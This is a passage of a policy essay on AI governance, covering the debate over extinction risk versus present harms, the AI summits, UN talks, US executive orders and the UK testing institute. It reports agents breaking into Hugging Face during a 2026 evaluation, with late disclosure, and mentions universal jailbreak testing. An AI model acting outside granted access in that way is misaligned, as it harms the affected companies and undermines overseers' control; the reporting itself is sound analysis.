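*Nature*'s editors and the DAIR authors were most suspicious of the companies. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument step by step and find most of it unsupported. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Drawing attention to dangers would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since it might well lead to more.

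In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the reverse of what we would expect if discussing distant risks led politicians to neglect present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. The Bletchley summit did concentrate on extreme risks, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting.

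Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation doesn't make the argument wrong, but the evidence is thin. The paper cites a few bills and corporate episodes, such as Google's chief executive calling his company's biased image generator unacceptable, and none of these show what companies said to legislators in private. The comparison with tobacco is also inconclusive, because a cigarette maker that admitted its product was deadly faced lawsuits at once, while an AI company that warns about a future system may face no liability until the system exists.

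A proper test of the distraction claim would compare each company's statements about extinction with its lobbying on bills about present harms. Even some who reject the claim think the results might embarrass certain firms. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), for example, in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, criticise executives who talk only about long-term risks while fighting meaningful regulation today.

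### The size of a risk and the politics of discussing it

Much of the dispute confuses the size of a risk with the question of who benefits from discussing it. An executive may exaggerate the danger of extinction to impress regulators, and the danger may still be real. A scientist's sincere warning can also give companies an excuse to neglect present harms. Evidence about motives therefore can't settle how large a risk is, and discussing a risk may do harm even if the risk is large.

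In his reply to *Nature*, Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the risk people accept in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a threat to the whole species. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would have to be extremely confident that its probability is below that limit. This is a strong argument for having some people study the risk, but it doesn't establish how many, and Price agrees that finite time and money force choices.

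The DAIR authors would reject the idea that experts can assess risks first and leave the politics until later, because choosing which risks to assess is already a political decision. They want gig workers, artists whose work companies have used, and migrants facing automated border controls to have a say in that decision. A government can meet part of this demand by letting such people propose risks for study, whatever method it uses to compare the risks.

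### Measures that serve both concerns

Even in March 2023, the two sides agreed on some measures. The pause letter called for watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real, and the DAIR statement endorsed this proposal, which its own authors had made two years earlier.

Tokson and colleagues, who are law professors, think such overlap is typical. Legislators can amend an existing law more easily than they can write a new one, so rules against today's harms make it easier to pass rules on more capable systems later. Fear of catastrophe can also bring votes and money from people who take little interest in privacy or discrimination. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023), Brauner and Chan made the related argument that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

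The main example in Tokson and colleagues' article is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same procedure can reveal toxic answers, dangerous knowledge and how easily a user can manipulate the model. Suppose a law gives an agency the power to order such tests and enough money for 1,000 hours of testing a year. The legal power, access to models and testing experience would help with both present harms and distant risks, but the hours would have to be divided, because a biologist looking for weapons knowledge and a specialist in discrimination looking for biased advice have to ask the model different questions. Somebody must decide how much time each of them gets.

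Other measures serve only one concern. Tokson and colleagues recall that Amazon's hiring algorithm downgraded women. An inspector could test similar software by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. This would show whether the software discriminates, but not whether people could lose control of a frontier model. The bill that Newsom vetoed had the opposite limitation. It covered the largest models, and he objected that smaller, specialised ones might be just as disruptive.

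Tokson and colleagues accept that particular uses of AI need rules of their own. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some trade-offs, for instance that removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk. The two concerns therefore support each other best when a government creates general powers, such as the power to demand tests or documents, because it can do so without settling which risk is larger. Dividing a budget does require that judgment, so the critics' worry about scarce resources is reasonable there.

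### The agent incidents of 2026

In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Hugging Face is the AI company where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter. AI systems acting outside human control had been a standard example of a distant risk.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone explain why the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mislead. People who use them may be referring to how advanced the AI is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, or how extreme. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe one dispute in which this caused confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey suggesting that experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument had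 never depended on its arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

The table applies the four distinctions to some of the cases in the quarrel.

| | AI required | Effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased hiring software** | Current | Immediate | Well documented | Many individuals |
| **Inequality entrenched by today's algorithms** | Current | Over decades | Uncertain | Potentially a whole society |
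| **Agents breaking into a company** | Current | Immediate | Documented in 2026 | Limited so far |
| **Extinction caused by superintelligent AI** | Far more advanced | Unknown date | Speculative | Everyone |

The break-in was an actual case of a kind of loss of control that had until then been speculative. It was much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, which would require far greater abilities and a failure that nobody could contain. People had called both risks "distant", but a critic can now consistently demand action on rogue agents while remaining sceptical about extinction.

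The remedies in the DAIR statement also suit the new incidents. The statement holds the builders of a system accountable, not the system itself, and calls for companies to document their models and answer for what the models produce. A government could apply the same principle to a company whose agents attack somebody else's computers. The company can't put off that duty by calling the danger hypothetical.

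Competition for resources may nevertheless have grown. A real attack, unlike a thought experiment, requires investigators and emergency meetings, which leaves officials less time to address harms from hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi's results can't show whether this is happening, because their study measured public opinion in 2024, not how officials spend their time.

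## What practical measures have international summits and UN talks produced?

Governments have discussed the largest risks of AI mainly at international meetings. They have held four AI summits since November 2023, and the United Nations opened its own talks in July 2026. None of these meetings produced a binding rule. The results that changed practice came mostly from side agreements among smaller groups, especially one on testing AI models before release.

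### Four summits

In *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India trace how the agenda changed from one summit to the next. The table combines their comparison with the lists of signatories.

| Summit | Main subject | Countries endorsing the main text | Notable absentees | Uses of "AI safety" in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park**, November 2023 | Risks of frontier models | 28, plus the EU | Russia | 15 |
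| **Seoul**, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10, plus the EU | China, India, Brazil, Russia | 14 |
| **Paris**, February 2025 | Sustainability, human rights and inclusion | 57 or 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, UK | 6 |
| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | Use of AI and access to it | 87 to 92, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power | 0 |

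The UK convened the Bletchley summit so that governments could reach a shared view of what frontier models might do. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories, including China and the United States, accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies, though each country could choose its own.

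On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China or India, met executives from leading Western AI companies to discuss testing. The British chair described the outcome as an agreement on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The participants' own statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is looser, since governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances" to build testing capacity. No government gained a right to examine a model, and nobody said what would happen if a model did badly in testing.

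The statement still changed practice, because the UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute's first task was to have its tests ready for models due out the following year. The United States, Singapore and the EU also set up similar bodies.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several of the more ambitious ideas, which participants agreed to postpone until the summits in South Korea and France. Governments might give voluntary commitments a legal basis, or presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. They might test models during training as well as shortly before release, and limit how often a system may fail.

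The Seoul summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted, addressed part of the list. In the leaders' declaration, the same ten countries that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley called for more safety institutes and a network to connect them. Ministers from a wider group of 27 countries agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to identify the risks they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would manage them. On a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said most of these companies had since spent a lot of time writing such plans.

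France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the subject to include the environment, human rights and inclusion. The US and British governments refused to sign the final statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought the statement was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. US Vice President JD Vance wanted more discussion of AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could impede innovation. The statement did not include the shared thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. The main practical result was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that the hosts launched with initial commitments of $400 million.

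India's AI Impact Summit drew about 600,000 visitors and shifted the focus from governing frontier models to using AI in farming, health care, education and public services. The United States and the UK signed the declaration this time, along with China and Russia, but it committed them to little. In the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the signatories "take note of" most of the summit's initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without endorsing it, and describe almost all of the initiatives as voluntary. Counts of the endorsing countries differ, probably because some joined after the text first appeared.

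Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, also promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The statistics could help economists who disagree about whether AI is reducing employment among young workers, if companies publish enough detail to compare occupations.

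The summit also produced the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that have already helped people, with notes on the staff, money and equipment each one required. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. It needs few resources and suits common law courts, so several African countries could plausibly adopt it. Pilots there have begun. Singh and colleagues want the collection to include failures too, and warn that it will become an unreliable archive unless somebody pays for its upkeep.

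Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the aims are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The programme therefore mentions safety again. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, until 2025, will lead the preparations. Bharadwaj has separately proposed a shared institution modelled on CERN to audit AI models independently. Developing countries and start-ups could then use tests that only large companies and a few governments can now afford.

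### Dilution, or a needed change of subject?

The summit series began with a focus on safety, then shifted to action in Paris and impact in New Delhi. Critics can reasonably call this shift dilution. No summit gave voluntary commitments a legal basis or required developers to prove their models were safe, although participants at Bletchley had agreed to discuss both again. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week in New Delhi as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

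Singh and colleagues defend the shift toward use and access. Most countries will depend on AI models built by foreign companies, and a summit about frontier models gives their governments little to do. A health ministry there may need to know whether a model understands its patients before it worries about anyone losing control of the model. Some participants at Bletchley had pointed out that developing countries would feel the effects of AI without having the means to build it. Testing in neglected languages is also a safety measure, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu or Swahili.

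Carnegie India advised the working group that produced the Impact Commons, so its scholars are not neutral judges of the summit. But their collection contains good evidence that promises about present effects were no firmer than promises about distant risks. In New Delhi, India joined voluntary principles on energy-efficient AI while companies announced enormous data centres. Adarsh Ranjan, another contributor, points out that companies can build data centres in India without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and that the government's efficiency guidelines carry no penalties. He cites an estimate that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025.

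The critics are right that the texts were diluted, but there was less to dilute than the early speeches implied, since the Bletchley Declaration didn't oblige anyone to do anything either. The loss of continuity was more serious, because each host chose a new subject and invited signatures on a new text, so nobody had to explain what had happened to the previous promises. Juha Heikkilä, who advises the European Commission on international AI policy, said on a panel transcribed by Digital Watch that people need to know whether governments and companies put such measures into practice and how well they worked, but the summits have no standing procedure for finding out.

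### The International AI Safety Report

Two products of the early summits continued from one host to the next, the first of which was a scientific assessment. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley to lead a "State of the Science" report, with advisers from the participating countries. His team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, before Paris. Two shorter updates followed that autumn because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

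The report gives people from rival countries and companies a common description of the risks. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, drew on it at the Geneva panel when he divided frontier risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and damage to society at large. Its influence on rules is harder to trace because no government has committed at a summit to a specific step in response to a specific finding.

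Other scientists have tried to bring the assessment closer to practice. In May 2026 researchers met in Singapore to agree on next steps for AI safety research, and published the result as a complement to Bengio's report. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers include Casper and Mindermann (2026). The contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and several government institutes. They agreed on priorities such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

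Their most important point for diplomats is that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If so, another round of shared scientific work would leave much of the problem in place, because there would still need to be someone with the power and the will to make developers use the methods.

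### The network of testing institutes

The other lasting product was a group of government institutes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after leaders meeting in Seoul had called for it. Its members wanted test results to be comparable across countries.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began by trying the same tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its ability in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Suppose, for example, that a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt at each task will report 30%. An institute that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.7⁵,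 or about 83%. If two governments using these different methods had agreed to restrict models that score above 50%, only the one allowing five attempts would restrict this model.

In 2025 the network tested models in ten languages, then tested whether AI agents would leak private data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. These exercises improved the testing methods, but developers did not have to pass them before selling a model.

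The institutes' names and priorities then changed. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singh and colleagues report that the institutes now concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and have moved away from bias and freedom of speech. Testing has continued despite the change in political mood, but it no longer covers part of its original subject. For people who worry that distant risks displace attention to present harms, this shift is a better example than the surveys of public opinion.

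### The UN talks

The summits depend on a host's invitation, but in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a more permanent arrangement, with one body for science and another for diplomacy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. They serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss what to do.

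The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Panel presented its first assessment there. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the discussions on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. They welcomed the meeting as a first step, but complained two months later that the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other.

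Although both groups were in Geneva that week, presenting a finding to diplomats does not oblige them to respond to it. If the Panel reported next year that AI agents could copy themselves between data centres, the diplomats could move on to the next agenda item without responding. In climate negotiations, by contrast, a standing committee of government delegates has the job of considering the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

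The co-leads want a formal channel from the Panel into the Dialogue before its next session in May 2027. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Bogantes Zamora also propose other steps that the UN could take immediately:

- The UN would draw up a common baseline for safety from existing documents, such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct, the companies' Seoul commitments and current engineering standards.
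- A trust fund like the IPCC's would pay for governments, researchers and campaigners with little money to attend.
- A small group of countries would run joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. Financial regulators already run such trials across borders.

The paper calls these "no regret" actions with no downside, which is a little generous. A baseline made from existing documents could take years to negotiate, and governments might then treat it as the most they need to do. Still, the formal channel would cost almost nothing, and the sandboxes could begin with three or four willing countries. Most of the actions would improve the talks themselves, and only the sandboxes would put officials in direct contact with an AI product.

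The co-leads' larger aims are for independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and for developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Participants at Bletchley had discussed several of these ideas almost three years earlier. In November 2026, at a meeting of Pacific Rim governments in Shenzhen, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, still spoke of "the absence of any global governance around AI". According to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*, he wanted countries at least to develop ways of monitoring AI and share what they learn from incidents.

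### Ozone and recombinant DNA

International talks on other technologies have sometimes led to rules within a few years. The best-known example is the treaties on the ozone layer. By the early 1980s many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and share information but did not limit CFCs. At that point they had achieved little more than governments later would at Bletchley, but they had also agreed to hold regular conferences of the members and set a procedure for adding stricter agreements.

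Two months after countries signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet established the cause when 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it within about a decade. Governments could calculate their consumption by adding production and imports, subtracting exports, and weighting each gas by its power to destroy ozone. For example, CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6, so a country that made 100 tonnes of it, imported 20 and exported 40 had a consumption of 0.6 × 80 = 48 tonnes.

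The negotiators expected to learn more, so they required a review of the limits at least every four years in light of new science and technology. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of the members' consumption could tighten existing limits for all members. By the time the members met in London in June 1990, scientists had confirmed that CFCs were to blame. The members replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, added more chemicals and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. China and India, which had stayed out, joined over the next two years.

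Biologists working on recombinant DNA acted before they held their main discussion. By 1974 they could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. That July a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not acquire naturally. Researchers generally complied.

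In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how paused research on recombinant DNA could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each type of experiment. The least risky needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few of the most dangerous experiments should not be attempted yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Because the NIH funded much of the research, a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. The NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

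Many people compare the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training with the request that Berg's committee made. The biologists asked for much less. They named particular experiments that they could do themselves, and they had planned a conference at which to end the pause. The companies that would have had to pause AI training were in commercial competition. The biologists' pause was possible largely because people who did the work publicly supported it. By September 2026, as Finlay and Bogantes Zamora note, the heads of several leading AI companies were themselves calling for slower development, which makes the two cases more alike.

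### What AI talks have in common with these cases

Few companies make the most advanced AI models, just as few made CFCs. Sixteen companies could therefore sign the Seoul commitments in one day and cover most of the frontier. But Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. An agreement among the leading companies would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about a year at most, unless it also covered the companies that publish their models' weights.

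AI has no equivalent of the weighted tonne. The joint tests showed how easily two institutes could get different scores from one model. In Singapore in May 2026, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution called the basis for evaluation "thin", Computer Weekly reported in *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*. The Asilomar scientists couldn't measure their risk either, so they sorted experiments into broad classes and erred on the side of caution. This was acceptable partly because they expected to loosen the rules later. AI negotiators could copy this method more easily than the ozone limits.

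CFC producers could also sell substitutes, and the largest, DuPont, had good reason to expect a market for them once the old gases were illegal. A company that holds back a more capable AI model usually has nothing equally profitable to sell instead. But some measures don't require holding back a model. To help prevent AI-generated sexual images of children, a developer can filter such material out of its training data and still sell the model. The Singapore participants consider the science in this area comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards. Talks on this subject could therefore move to rules much sooner than talks on loss of control.

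It is harder to find a government or funder willing to enforce the result. The United States pressed for strong limits on CFCs, and members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. The NIH controlled the grants. Private investors now pay for most frontier AI, and in New Delhi the US delegation strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally. The US government could change its position after a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned at the Singapore conference that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl would lead people to demand that AI be shut down altogether. The ozone hole was a more useful warning because it frightened governments while they could still prevent most of the harm.

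The procedural condition is the easiest to meet. The ozone negotiators spent five years improving one set of agreements, while the AI summits produced four declarations with different signatories, none of which amended the one before. The UN Dialogue meets every year and is open to all member states, so it could in time provide a lasting framework, although its first session ended with a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated text. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the 2027 summit, said that he wanted "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The hosts could begin by reviewing what governments and companies did about their promises from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi before asking anyone to sign a fifth declaration.

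## What happens when a government begins with deadlines and testing?

A government can give its own officials tasks and deadlines, while a summit host can only invite other governments to act. The United States has repeatedly set such deadlines through executive orders, which a president signs without a vote in Congress. The United Kingdom built a laboratory for testing AI models before Parliament had passed any law about them. Both governments got results within months, but much of what they built depended on the voluntary cooperation of AI companies and the support of the next people in office.

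### The record up to 2022

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, US agencies already had three sets of binding instructions on AI. President Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership required them to promote AI research and plan how they would regulate the technology. His 2020 order on trustworthy AI required them to publish lists of the AI they used. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required central offices to write guidance and prepare to hire more specialists. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether officials had done what these texts required.

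The researchers split the texts into 45 requirements, one for each thing an official had to publish, review or budget for. In October and November 2022 they searched for public evidence that each had been met. A requirement with a date and a product was easy to judge because they could check whether the report existed. Many others had no date or no defined product, and for these they interpreted ambiguities in the agencies' favour.

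| | Done | Not done | Could not be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI leadership order (2019)** | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| **Trustworthy AI order (2020)** | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| **AI in Government Act (2020)** | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| **All 45 requirements** | 27% | 16% | 58% |

The overall share comes to 12 requirements, although the paper's text gives 11. An agency may have acted without telling anyone, so the large unconfirmed share doesn't prove neglect. But the rules were meant partly to let the public see what agencies were doing with AI.

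The statute had the worst record, because officials met none of its four dated requirements. The government's personnel office, for example, was supposed to create an official job category for AI specialists by July 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, was supposed to issue guidance on their use of AI by October 2021. Officials completed more of the two orders' tasks that had a date and a specific product, but two of the documents came about 16 months late.

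A count of finished tasks is also a poor guide to their quality. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI, and only five of the 41 that the researchers examined had done so. Those five included the Department of Energy, which had written "None" in every section of its plan, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four actions it intended to take.

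Of 37 large departments and agencies, 21 had not published a list of their AI uses. Nobody had told agencies whether they had to reply if they used no AI, so a missing list could mean neglect or nothing to report. Lawrence and colleagues advised anyone writing such a mandate to specify which agencies it covers, what counts as AI and how to interpret a missing reply. They also asked Congress for money to hire experts and asked senior officials for more attention.

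### A hundred tasks in a year

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set many more dates, giving officials 90, 150, 180 or 270 days to finish particular tasks. Within 90 days the Commerce Department had to require reports from any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The developer had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and what its red teams had found. Congress had never voted for this duty, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence.

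A year later the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than 100 in all, on schedule. The White House was assessing its own work, and completing an action often meant publishing a document. Still, this was a large improvement on the record of 2022, probably because most tasks had an owner and a deadline and the White House reported on progress every few months.

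The deadlines came without enough money or staff. In Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024), Divyansh Kaushik, a science policy specialist, blamed Congress and the White House science office for years of neglecting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had many of the technical tasks. Chloe Autio, a consultant, said agencies already struggled to recruit Silicon Valley engineers. Early in 2025, a follow-up study, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), examined whether agencies had appointed Chief AI Officers and published plans for managing their own AI. According to FedScoop's *Stanford report*, the researchers saw progress but still found limited transparency, scarce resources and uneven compliance.

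Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with his policy. Much of the finished work survived. Anyone could still use NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, and the government's testing institute continued under a new name. But the reporting duty for developers, the part of the order that constrained AI companies most, ended. It was among the easiest parts to remove because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not adopted it when the government changed.

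### One set of safeguards under two presidents

Biden's order also gave OMB 150 days to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB issued them on the last day allowed, 28 March 2024, as memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum also supplied long-overdue guidance that the AI in Government Act, passed more than three years earlier, had required by October 2021.

Under M-24-10, for example, a benefits agency that used AI software to decide which disability claims to refuse had to test it in realistic conditions, check it for discrimination and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency also had to tell refused claimants that AI had influenced the decision and usually offer them review by a person. An agency that could not do all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the software, unless it obtained an extension of up to a year or its Chief AI Officer waived a requirement.

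In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI covered** | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses | A single "high-impact" category |
| **Before use** | Testing, impact assessment and independent evaluation | Testing and an impact assessment with independent review |
| **Discrimination** | A separate duty to find and reduce it | No separate duty; the assessment covers civil rights |
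| **People affected** | Notice, human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| **Deadline** | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The new memorandum is weaker on discrimination and notice, but the main safeguards are similar. An agency must still test the software before using it, let claimants appeal to a person and stop using a system that fails the requirements, unless it has a waiver. These safeguards outlasted the order that prompted them, partly because two statutes still required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI. The new government could rewrite the guidance but not leave agencies without any. Many agencies had also appointed Chief AI Officers, and the new memorandum kept that post.

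The change still gave an agency that had missed the first deadline another 16 months, during which its software could go on refusing claims. The Federation of American Scientists, writing about AI in Medicare, argues that such safeguards determine whether people experience the technology as a helpful tool or an unaccountable gatekeeper.

Outsiders can see only part of what agencies did by April 2026. Agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses and a summary of any waivers. They must document the safeguards and be ready to show them to OMB, but they don't have to publish the test results or the impact assessments. Large agencies posted their 2025 lists around January 2026, before the April deadline, so the lists for 2026 are the first that can show how many high-impact systems met it. A rejected claimant can learn from such a list that the agency uses AI on disability claims, and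 perhaps that it reports having tested the software, but not how often the software was wrong.

### A testing body without a statute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models (general-purpose AI models). In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce, and at the Bletchley summit in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute could start so quickly because it was part of a government department, and ministers can hire staff and spend an approved budget on research without a new law.

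Access to the models was harder to get, because the companies owned them. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The promise had no legal force and did not define "early". In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had still not let the institute test models before release. Cooperation had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The American institute had signed its own voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

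The body, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its methods is to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. In tests on requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This testing is useful to the companies as well as the public because government specialists attack the safeguards before criminals do, which helps to explain why companies cooperate without a law requiring it.

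The same arrangement limits what the institute can do. A company decides which models to submit and how long the testers have, and it may release a model regardless of what they find. Suppose the testers ask for three weeks with a model and its developer offers four days because a competitor is about to launch. The testers can accept or refuse, but if they refuse, the public may never learn that they asked for more time. They also have to consider whether a harsh public report would lead the company to give them less time or access next time, though I know of no case of this happening.

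British governments have promised a law but have not introduced one. The Conservatives decided in March 2023 to rely on existing regulators. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, it said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. The press reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, at first to stay close to the Trump administration and avoid deterring AI companies, and later to combine it with rules on copyright, which artists and AI companies were disputing. The institute's success may also have made a law seem less urgent, since ministers could point to tests already under way.

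The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. Such a bill would go well beyond the earlier promise about a handful of companies and would probably take longer to write than one that only gave the institute a right to test models.

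### The White House Accord

In the United States, the agent break-ins of 2026 increased pressure for new controls. OpenAI and other companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Trump rejected calls for more regulation and instead signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The same day, he ordered agencies to adopt "super intelligence", or SI, as his administration's new name for AI.

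The signatories promised four layers of control. On 3 December they met administration officials and set the first dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* cites a White House statement for those dates.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor what models can do, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
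| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December |
| **External auditor** | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January |

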